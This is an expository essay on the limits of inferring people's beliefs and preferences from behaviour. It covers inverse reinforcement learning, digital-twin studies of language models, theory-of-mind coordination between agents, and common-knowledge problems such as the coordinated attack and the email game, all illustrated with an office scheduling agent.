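If Ana wrongly thinks the meeting is in room A and doesn't care about coffee, p might be 0.8 and c might be 0. Room A is then worth 8 to her and room B is worth 2. If she knows the meeting is in B but badly wants coffee, p is 0 and c might be 12, which makes A worth 12 and B worth 10. She walks to A in both cases. Suppose the agent then sends her a message saying that the meeting is in B, and she believes it, so p is now 0. She turns round if she was mistaken about the room, because A is now worth nothing to her, but she keeps walking to A if she wanted coffee, because she already knew where the meeting was.

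Many other values of p and c would also lead her to A. Her walk does rule some out, because the condition for choosing A simplifies to 20p + c > 10. The agent starts out knowing neither value. If it knew that coffee was worth 2 to her, it could infer that p was above 0.4, and if it knew that p was 0.1, it could infer that coffee was worth more than 8.

Watching Ana for longer may not help. Suppose she chooses as in the earlier planning model, where the gap between two options determines how often she picks the better one. If her beliefs and tastes stayed the same for hundreds of mornings, an agent that knew how error-prone she was could calculate the gap from how often she went to room A. If the gap is 6, then 20p + c = 16, which is one equation with two unknowns. A mistaken Ana with p = 0.8 and c = 0 and a well-informed Ana with p = 0 and c = 16 both satisfy it, so they would go to room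 A equally often, however long the agent watched.

### Ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step. An algorithm looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function that explains it. When the policy is a person's behaviour, the reward function represents their preferences.

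Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The planning model in the Bayesian calculation about Ana was one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. Several reward functions can lead to the same policy, and then an observer can learn from the policy only that the true reward function is one of them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this in 2000, in the paper that introduced the inverse reinforcement learning problem.

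Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of Ana's utilities, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which option she prefers. But a reward for drinking coffee and a reward for being in room A produce the same behaviour only while the coffee machine is in room A. If somebody moves it, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. If the person always chooses the best option, an observer can in theory resolve this second kind of ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments.

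The behavioural model will also be wrong. Most algorithms assume that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, despite plenty of evidence against both assumptions. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human choice will ever be free of such errors, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. They cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. The scheduling agent could easily make that mistake. If the door of room B is stuck and the agent has no information about it, Ana's choice of room A will look like a preference.

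How much it matters if an agent infers the wrong reward function depends on what the agent is for. Skalse and Abate note that an algorithm that only has to imitate someone can use a wrong reward function, provided it helps with the imitation. An agent that acts on someone's behalf needs a reward function that matches what that person actually wants.

### When rationality is unknown as well

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn about a person without assuming anything about how rational they are. They divided the person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs, so Ana's mistake about the room would belong to her planner. To make the task otherwise as easy as possible, they assumed that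 the observer understands the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation that can arise there.

This observer still can't identify Ana's reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy, so Ana's behaviour is consistent with every possible reward function.

Nobody would take that planner seriously, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations of Ana's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

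- She wants nothing, and has a fixed habit for every situation.
- She is perfectly rational, and at each moment she wants to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational. At each moment she wants to avoid what she does, and she always picks the worst option.

Any explanation that fits Ana also yields her policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Each absurd explanation is the policy plus a few lines of code, so none is much longer than the shortest explanation.

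Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Suppose that Ana wants to attend her meetings and is fairly good at getting to them. One can reverse both halves, so that she wants to miss her meetings and is bad at getting what she wants, to exactly the same degree. Write P for her planner and R for her reward, and let −P be the planner that treats any reward as P would treat its negative. Then

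(−P)(−R) = P(R)

Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, and a program for one is only a few symbols longer than a program for the other.

The result assumes a programming language that can express simple operations, such as negation or picking the largest of several numbers, in short programs. The theorem would fail in a language contrived so that the true explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of human choice would need a lot of detail about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on the conjecture.

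Since all of these explanations predict the same behaviour, choosing a wrong one does no harm until the agent acts on what it thinks she wants. If it decides that she has been trying to miss her meetings and failing, it will try to help by sending her to the wrong room. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function it has not ruled out would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

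Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind, and the theorem gives good reason to think that an artificial agent needs something similar. Designers can build in the assumption that people usually manage to do what they want, which rules out the mirror image. That assumption is less useful on the morning of Ana's walk, because the agent has to decide whether this is one of the times when she has failed to.

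### A known goal and an optimal agent

The agent might still have trouble even if it knew what Ana wanted and could count on her to choose well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines this case for AI systems. The observer knows the system's utility, and the system always chooses what it expects to be best. The paper also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment it is used to. The observer has full data on those effects but doesn't know the system's world model, its picture of what causes what.

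In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to make as many patients as possible better. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and takes the value 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't see. The question is what the AI will do for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Two world models fit all the data:

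| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Better on treatment 0 / 1, no second drug | With second drug, first world model | With second drug, second world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| All patients | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

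Without the second drug, the two models make the same predictions. With it, an AI that has the first model will prefer treatment 1, and an AI that has the second model will prefer treatment 0. The models' predictions differ only for patients whose blood pressure is usually 0, because nobody has seen what happens to those patients when it is 1.

The observer can still work out how far apart the treatments could be in the AI's view. Among the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 1 helps everyone and treatment 0 helps half, so these patients add 0.4 to treatment 1's success rate and 0.2 to treatment 0's. The other 60 per cent could respond in any way to either treatment. In the worst case for treatment 1, all of them get better on treatment 0 and none on treatment 1, so the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0,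 the reverse happens and its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. With no data, both figures would be −1, so the data narrow the range but do not settle the choice.

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, whichever of the admissible world models it has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI has only two treatments to choose from, so the two definitions are equivalent in its case. It meets neither, because it might consider either treatment the worse one. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the worst case for treatment 1 were above zero. That would happen if more than two thirds of patients already had a blood pressure of 1 and the treatments worked as well for them as before. An observer can therefore predict more when the new situation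 closely resembles one that was common in the old data.

If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the observer cannot rule anything out. Even in familiar conditions, an observer cannot recover some of the AI's beliefs from its behaviour. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell from any record of a system's decisions whether the system believes it is being fair, where fair means that it would expect the same outcome for someone had they belonged to a different group.

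The same problem can arise with Ana. Suppose she has attended fifty meetings, all held in room A and all listed there on the calendar. She may believe that meetings are held wherever the calendar lists them, or that they are always in room A. Her record fits both beliefs perfectly, and she wants to attend in either case. If the agent moves the next meeting to room B and updates the calendar, she will go to B if she holds the first belief and to A if she holds the second.

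The theorem is about AI systems, and its numbers don't transfer to people. The scheduling agent doesn't know Ana's utilities and can't assume that she always picks the best option. It also can't assume that her beliefs are correct, since it is often trying to find out whether they are. Without these assumptions, even more explanations fit her behaviour. The theorem's negative result therefore still applies to her. If behaviour alone isn't enough to predict what an optimal system with a known goal will do in a new situation, it isn't enough to predict what Ana will do. The theorem also establishes what an observer can safely rule out, but that part applies to Ana only with further assumptions about people.

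### What narrows the possibilities

An agent often needs only a bound on how much someone values something. Suppose it can assume that nobody on the team values a coffee at more than 3 when the meeting is worth 10. It can then infer from Ana's walk that p is above 0.35. More usefully, it can infer that once a message brings p down to 0, room B will be worth 10 to her and room A at most 3. The agent can therefore be confident that the message will get her to go to room B, even though it has only a rough idea of what she believes and doesn't know how much she likes coffee.

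The bounds in the medical example also loosen only gradually when their assumptions fail. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs to differ slightly from the truth, the figures of −0.4 and −0.8 became −0.55 and −0.88.

Observing behaviour in varied situations also helps. If someone moves the coffee machine to room B, the mistaken Ana still goes to A, because she expects 8 there and 2 in B, while the Ana who wants coffee goes to B, where she gets both coffee and the meeting. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer gets tighter bounds from a system grounded in several environments than from one grounded in a single environment. Messaging Ana is also an easy experiment, because if she turns round on reading the message, she was probably mistaken.

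With enough control over the experiments, an observer can recover beliefs in detail. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals and an observer who chooses the goals. The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed, and the option it goes for indicates which one is more likely to work. After many such choices, the observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

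√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures its failures, so δ = 0.1 means it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 50 and about 0.05 when n is 200. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method gives no information about an agent that only pursues immediate results.

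This is compatible with the medical example, where the observer could watch but not set new goals. The scheduling agent is much closer to that position, because it can't give Ana two hundred carefully designed errands, and her colleagues would object if it moved the coffee machine to see how she responded.

Someone with the opposite wishes and the opposite way of planning would respond identically in every experiment, so no experiment can rule out this mirror-image explanation. To do so, the agent needs assumptions like the ones people share about each other. Language models may have learned many of these from human writing, and researchers can test whether they are enough for a model to work out what a particular person thinks.

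### How well do models predict particular people?

The usual test uses a digital twin, a language model that is given information about one real person and then answers questions as that person would. Researchers compare its answers with the person's own. The twin's task is easier than the scheduling agent's in one way, because the twin usually starts with hours of what the person has said about themselves.

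Early results looked impressive. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then built a digital twin from each transcript. In the first version of the study, the twins matched people's answers to a national social survey 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Twins built only from demographic facts scored about 70 per cent on the same measure, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). A second project, Twin-2K-500, built twins from survey answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 71.7 per cent, which is 87.7 per cent of people's own consistency when they answered again.

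Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well a model would do with no information about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins, each given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, the same language model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of the twins' advantage over random answers therefore came from predicting how people in general answer, not from information about the individual.

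Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people. For each outcome, they correlated participants' answers with their twins' answers. The correlation averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins. They liken the 0.20 correlation to the one between height and intelligence. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1, which they used for most of the study.

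On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer correctly even when their humans had not. This kind of error is especially relevant to false beliefs, because a scheduling agent that knows where the meeting is could similarly assume that Ana knows.

Randomness in people's answers seems to explain only part of the low correlation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart, and measured how far each person's answers departed from the average answer to each question. About 61 per cent of the variation in these departures was stable from one occasion to the next, but the twins' predictions explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. Nearly all of the stable part was specific to particular questions, such as whether someone likes jazz or dislikes cilantro, and very little came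 from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of this question-specific part, while the language model recovered about 10 per cent.

The poor predictions are partly due to the models. An ordinary statistical regression on the same personal records explained about 15 per cent of the variation, roughly three times as much as the language model, although the regression also had other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. But 15 per cent is only a quarter of the 61 per cent of variation that is stable. Even several hundred facts about a person may reveal little about how they will answer a new question, as one would expect if evidence about one situation is only a weak guide to behaviour in another.

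In an office, the agent would mostly have to rely on people's messages. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. Neither providing the posts nor adding more of them consistently made the answers more accurate. The models' answers often placed people with unusually high or low scores on a trait close to average. When GPT-4 received a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, it answered fairly consistently with them, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. So it could apparently play a character described to it, but struggled to infer the character from the posts. All four models are old by now, and newer ones may infer more from the same posts.

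Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report the strongest evidence on the other side. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 unseen questions. With basic demographics, the correlation for their best method was 0.30. It rose steadily as they added more of each person's answers, reaching 0.59 with all of them, three times the figure that Peng and colleagues found. This shows that a language model can make good use of information about an individual. However, Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the test questions at random from the same survey, and only about 4 per cent concerned attitudes, values or personality. Far more were about work, housing, income and migration, where one fact about a person's life often implies another. Such information would also help the scheduling agent predict that someone with a school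 run will be late, but it would help less in predicting what they will think of a new proposal.

Twins have also improved at predicting attitudes. In the 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews. Twins given only demographic facts matched the person's answer 60.4 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 59.3 per cent scored by always choosing the most common answer. Twins given both interviews and survey answers reached 72.8 per cent, while people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Adding the interviews and survey answers therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic twins' accuracy and people's own consistency. The better-informed twins' answers also matched the person's more often than they matched a generic simulation's, the opposite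 of what Peng and colleagues had found.

The improvement did not extend to choices with money at stake. Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma and games about trusting a stranger with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the twins with the most information, 0.27 for the demographic twins, and 0.28 when the average choice was predicted for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so the choices weren't random.

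If Ana has faced the same choice before, her past choices are probably a better guide than a general profile of her, just as participants' own earlier answers were. A detailed profile may help the agent predict her opinions on a new subject, but it seems to help much less in predicting what she will do when her interests conflict with her colleagues'. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how they act on them under different incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice may also depend on what they expect the other player to do, and someone's account of their own life may contain very little about that.

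## What happens when every member models every other?

So far, the scheduling agent has mostly had to predict people who weren't trying to predict it. But Ben may choose a room by guessing where Ana will go, while Ana chooses by guessing where Ben will go. A partner model that works well on someone who ignores the observer can fail here, because Ben's choice depends on his model of Ana, which depends on how he thinks she models him.

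### Two drivers who both swerve

Two cars approach each other on a narrow road. Each driver expects the other to go straight, so each swerves. If they swerve to the same side of the road, they crash, although either would have been safe if the other had gone straight.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, use this example to explain a pattern they found in agents built on a language model. They gave the agents different orders of theory of mind:

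- An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and responds to the current situation.
- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts what such a partner would do, and chooses the best response.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1 and does the same.

In one task, two agents repeatedly choose between A and B without communicating. They get 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Over 15 rounds, an agent can score at most 75. In the simplest version, each agent sees only what its partner chose in the previous round, and the game starts with both agents on the same option.

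Suppose two agents have both just chosen A, and they succeed if one switches to B and the other stays. An order-0 agent sees that its partner chose A, so it switches. An order-1 agent predicts that switch, so it stays. An order-2 agent predicts that its partner will stay, so it switches. Two order-1 agents both stay on A for all 15 rounds, each expecting the other to switch.

Mu and colleagues call two agents aligned if their orders differ by exactly one. They also tested pairs on a small grid, where one agent had to step away from its own goal to let the other past, and in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. In both tasks, fewer steps are better, and a pair that failed was assigned the maximum.

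| Orders of the two agents | Points in the A/B game (out of 75) | Steps on the narrow grid (limit 30) | Steps in Overcooked (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 7–8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7–8 | 49–51 |

In the active inference study by Pitliya and colleagues, an agent with theory of mind swapped places with a partner that had none. The study left open what happens when both agents have it. In Mu and colleagues' grid experiment, two agents with first-order theory of mind never got past each other within the limit.

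Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner. It runs three models of the partner, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and tracks how often each predicts the partner's moves correctly. One version always uses the model with the fewest mistakes. Another picks a model at random, with weights that favour the more accurate ones. Each mistake cuts a model's weight by about 63 per cent.

Both versions worked well with partners of a fixed order, scoring between 70 and 75 in the A/B game. But when the version that relies on the best record played against a copy of itself, it scored 0. The two copies probably updated their estimates of each other at the same time, so they kept clashing. The version with some randomness scored 68 against itself.

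A much simpler agent, one that tosses a coin after every clash and otherwise repeats its last choice, would have done about as well in this game. Whatever its partner does, it has an even chance of ending the clash in each round, so it loses one round on average and scores about 70 without modelling anyone. The pair needs a way to break the tie here. The coin would help less in a kitchen, where agents can obstruct each other in more ways. There, the adaptive agents finished quickly even with their own copies, in about 51 steps.

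The effect of alignment also depends on the task. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the A/B game and made the model's choices more random, misaligned pairs scored between 35 and 66, and one aligned pair scored only 46.5. In Overcooked, with a range of partners, the better adaptive agent averaged 48 steps, barely fewer than the 49 averaged by a standard reinforcement learning agent with no explicit partner model. The main experiments all used pairs of agents running on the same model, Llama 3.3.

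### Why confirmations never end

The drivers could avoid a crash by talking to each other, but if messages can get lost, talking doesn't make anyone certain. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, tell it this way. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at the same time they will win, but if only one attacks he will lose. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. On this particular night, every message gets through:

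1. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and B receives it. B now knows the plan. But A doesn't know that the message arrived, so he will not attack yet.
2. B sends a confirmation, and A receives it. A now knows that B knows the plan. But B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it.
3. A confirms the confirmation, and B receives this too. B now knows that A knows that B knows the plan. But A can't tell whether his last message arrived, and B won't attack without it.

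Each message adds one level of knowledge and leaves its sender in doubt about the next level. To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some number is, and take the smallest. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. A smaller number would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this number was the smallest.

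What the generals lack is common knowledge, which Lewis required for a convention. Halpern and Moses write E*φ* for "everyone in the group knows *φ*" and E²*φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*". Common knowledge is then the whole infinite series:

C*φ* = E*φ* ∧ E²*φ* ∧ E³*φ* ∧ …

They proved that if a method guarantees that the generals attack together, the attack must be common knowledge when it happens. They also proved that messages which might not arrive can never create common knowledge.

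Real people settle for good odds instead of insisting on certainty as the generals do. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that the problem can persist even then. The players in his example only want the best expected result, but they still fail to coordinate after any finite number of messages.

Suppose a client is in town on 20 per cent of mornings, and Ana and Ben each gain 1 if they both go to see her. Anyone who goes alone, or when there is no client, loses 2. Staying at work gains nothing. Only Ana finds out directly whether the client is in town. If the client is, Ana's computer emails Ben's, his automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost. Going is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to go.

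Suppose Ben has received no message. The chance that there is no client was 0.8, while the chance that there is one and the first message got lost was only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. There is probably no client, so he stays.

Now suppose Ana knows that the client is in town but has had no confirmation. Either her message got lost (probability 0.1), or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). So the chance that Ben received nothing is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53 per cent, and in that case he stays. Ana can be at most 47 per cent confident that he will go, so she stays too.

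Next, suppose Ben has received Ana's message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. By the same calculation, there is a 53 per cent chance that his confirmation got lost. If it did, Ana would be in the position just described and would stay, so Ben also stays, even though both now know about the client.

If Ana receives that confirmation but no reply to her next message, the same argument applies to her, and so on for any number of messages. More reliable email doesn't help, because if each message gets lost with probability *ε*, the chance that an unanswered message was itself lost is 1/(2 − *ε*), which is always above a half.

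### How much certainty a group needs

This seems absurd, because people often use email to arrange client visits. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) offered an explanation that replaces knowledge with a high degree of belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end. They showed that when *p* is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would with common knowledge.

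An endless series of nearly certain beliefs is easier to reach than an endless series of certain ones, because one email can produce it. Suppose Ana's computer sends a single message and nobody expects a confirmation. If it arrives, Ben is certain that there is a client and that he has the message. Ana is 90 per cent sure that he has it. Ben knows that she is 90 per cent sure, because she always is after sending a message, and she is 90 per cent sure that he knows this. Every further belief in the series is also held with at least 90 per cent certainty. Ana's expected gain from going is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so she goes, and so does Ben.

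The automatic confirmations therefore made things worse. With them, Ana has reason to take silence as a sign that a message was lost, whereas she could infer nothing from it before. Every exchange also ends with one of the two hearing nothing back.

The payoffs also matter. If going alone meant losing only 0.5, Ana would need to be just over 33 per cent confident that Ben would go. She could then go without a confirmation, and Ben could go whenever her first message reached him.

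*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages rarely fail, the players can choose the riskier and more rewarding action, and how the communication works matters more than the length of the chain of knowledge. A scheduling agent could be this mediator, emailing Ana and Ben separately. If each message has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, whoever receives one can be 90 per cent sure that the other did too, which is above two thirds.

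This gets harder in a larger group because small doubts about each member add up. If all six members of the team had to go, going would be worthwhile for a member who had received a message only if messages were at least about 92 per cent reliable.

Computer scientists have also worked out how close to certainty the generals can get. In a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, one general secretly picks a random number between 1 and R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in his messages. Each general works out how many levels deep his knowledge of the plan goes, and attacks if he has received the number and his level is at least that high. The generals' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if the secret number equals the higher level. The chance of this is at most 1/R, even if the enemy chooses which messengers to capture, provided he can't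 read the number. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, proved that no method can guarantee a lower risk. In the worst case, ten rounds leave a 10 per cent risk and a hundred rounds leave 1 per cent. An office usually needs far fewer messages because no enemy is trying to block them.

People in the same place can do better than any of this. Halpern and Moses illustrate it with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's but not their own, so both already know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father tells them this and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no, but when he asks again, both say yes.

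Both children already knew what the father told them, but before he spoke, Alice didn't know that Bob knew. She thought that she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud. After the announcement, she reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have realised straight away that he was the muddy one. He didn't, so she must be muddy. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

A public event like this supplies every level at once, without anyone thinking through the levels. Halpern and Moses note that the levels also collapse into one when several processors share a memory and base all their knowledge on it. A shared calendar would do the same for Ana's team if everyone read it constantly. People don't, so a notice on the calendar is weaker than an announcement in a room where everyone can see that the others are listening. Having everyone there also matters. *Faulty Communication*,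 a later paper on the email game, finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all together.

Knowing the facts may not be enough either. Suppose everyone can see that rooms A and B are both free, and Ben always takes the smaller one. The others can work out where he is going only if they know his rule. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves a similar result for two agents, one holding the number 0 and the other 1. If one of them silently picks the smaller number, its choice becomes common knowledge only if its rule is common knowledge too. A convention can make such a rule common knowledge.

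Nobody seems to have measured yet how well language models manage this. In the workshop proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, Song and colleagues propose an experiment in which several models have to unlock a door together. They would count the models as having approximate common knowledge when their beliefs agree, they have acknowledged one another's beliefs, and no model's beliefs have changed for three turns. However, every model can see a transcript of all the messages, which is close to a public announcement, so the experiment may be an easy test.

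### How the work grows with the group

Without a public event, members have to build the levels one at a time, through chains such as "Ben thinks that Carla thinks that Ana thinks the meeting has moved". By Lewis's count, each member of a team of six can have up to 125 third-order chains, and each member of a team of 20 can have up to 6,859. These counts are for a single question, and a group usually has several open at once.

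Computer scientists have shown that exact solutions can be impractical or impossible to compute, even for small groups. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues (2002) studied agents that share a goal but each see only part of the situation. Even for two agents planning a fixed number of steps, no algorithm can find the best joint plan in every case within a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Andersen (2011) studied planning that involves what agents know about one another's knowledge. If this knowledge about knowledge can be nested without limit, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists. When agents' interests differ, even finding an equilibrium can be hard. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou (2009) proved that this problem is among the hardest in a class for which researchers generally expect no fast method.

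These results are about handling worst cases and finding exact answers, and a team choosing a room doesn't need to do either. People also don't seem to reason very deeply. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fits behaviour in many games, and Mu and colleagues stopped at order 2 partly for this reason. Someone in a team of six who stops at order 2 has 5 + 25 = 30 chains to consider, and can ignore most of them.

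Shallow reasoning can even help. In the email game, Ana and Ben fail to coordinate because they follow an argument back through every message. If Ben instead treats a plan as settled after receiving two messages about it, and Ana expects him to, they can visit the client.

So the number of nested beliefs is a weaker objection to modelling minds than it first appears. But limiting the depth still leaves the drivers' problem. Mu and colleagues' order-1 agents reasoned in few steps and with little computation, and they failed because both stopped reasoning at the same depth.

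### A target that moves

Even a shallow model can go out of date because someone is using it. Suppose the scheduling agent learns that people arrive five minutes late, so it lists ten o'clock meetings as starting at 9:55. This works until people notice and start arriving at 10:05 again. They are now ten minutes behind the listed time, so the agent's old data no longer describe them.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games mutual modeling never settles down. In their example, two players each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. If the pennies match, A wins an ice cream for two heads or a milkshake for two tails. If they differ, B wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who played heads. Each player's tastes are fixed but unknown to the other.

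Suppose A's prediction makes heads the better choice, so A is certain to play heads. If B predicts well, she will expect this and play tails. But if A had predicted that, A would have played tails too. So if both players are certain what they will play, at least one of them has predicted badly.

The only way out is for someone to choose at random, and a perfectly rational player does that only if both options are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose B values the coke at 1.3, the chips at 1 and losing at 0. She wins the coke by playing tails against heads, and the chips by playing heads against tails. She is indifferent only if she thinks A will play heads with a probability of 1/2.3, or about 0.4348. She is certain to play heads if she predicts 0.43, and tails if she predicts 0.44. After any given number of days, she could have reached only a finite number of predictions, but her tastes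 could have taken any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they exactly match a prediction is zero.

That argument covers players who consider only the current round. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, regardless of their initial beliefs or how they learn. In some games, the players' predictions will be substantially wrong some fixed share of the time, no matter how long they play.

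The theorem has demanding conditions: the players must be perfectly rational, unsure of each other's tastes, and able to learn only from each other's moves. Most importantly for a team, the example needs a conflict of interest. A wants the pennies to match and B doesn't, so no pair of definite choices suits both. When Ana and Ben are trying to meet, both going to room A suits them both, and each can predict it correctly. The theorem is more relevant when Ben keeps looking for Ana to ask about the budget and she would rather he didn't find her.

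*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives an earlier and more encouraging result. Its players also repeat a game forever and know only their own payoffs. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict one another accurately, and their play approaches an equilibrium.

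The two results are consistent because that condition is hard to meet in games like the one with pennies. As Foster and Young explain, following the economist John Nachbar, a player only has to give the other's true strategy some positive probability, however small, to meet it. But if each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, each will nearly always have a definite best choice and make it. Neither is then tossing a coin, so each player's true strategy is one the other thinks impossible. Colleagues who have learned the same habits have a better chance of meeting the condition, since Ana has probably considered the way Ben actually chooses a room.

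Slightly less rational players can also do better. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, Foster and Young studied players who hold a hypothesis about their opponent, test it against recent moves, and replace it if it fails. These players choose options that are nearly, not exactly, the best, so they can randomise without a perfect tie. They come close to equilibrium most of the time. Prediction may also be easier for an outside observer, because the average behaviour of players who can't predict each other can still be regular. A scheduling agent that only has to order lunch for the usual number of people may be such an observer.

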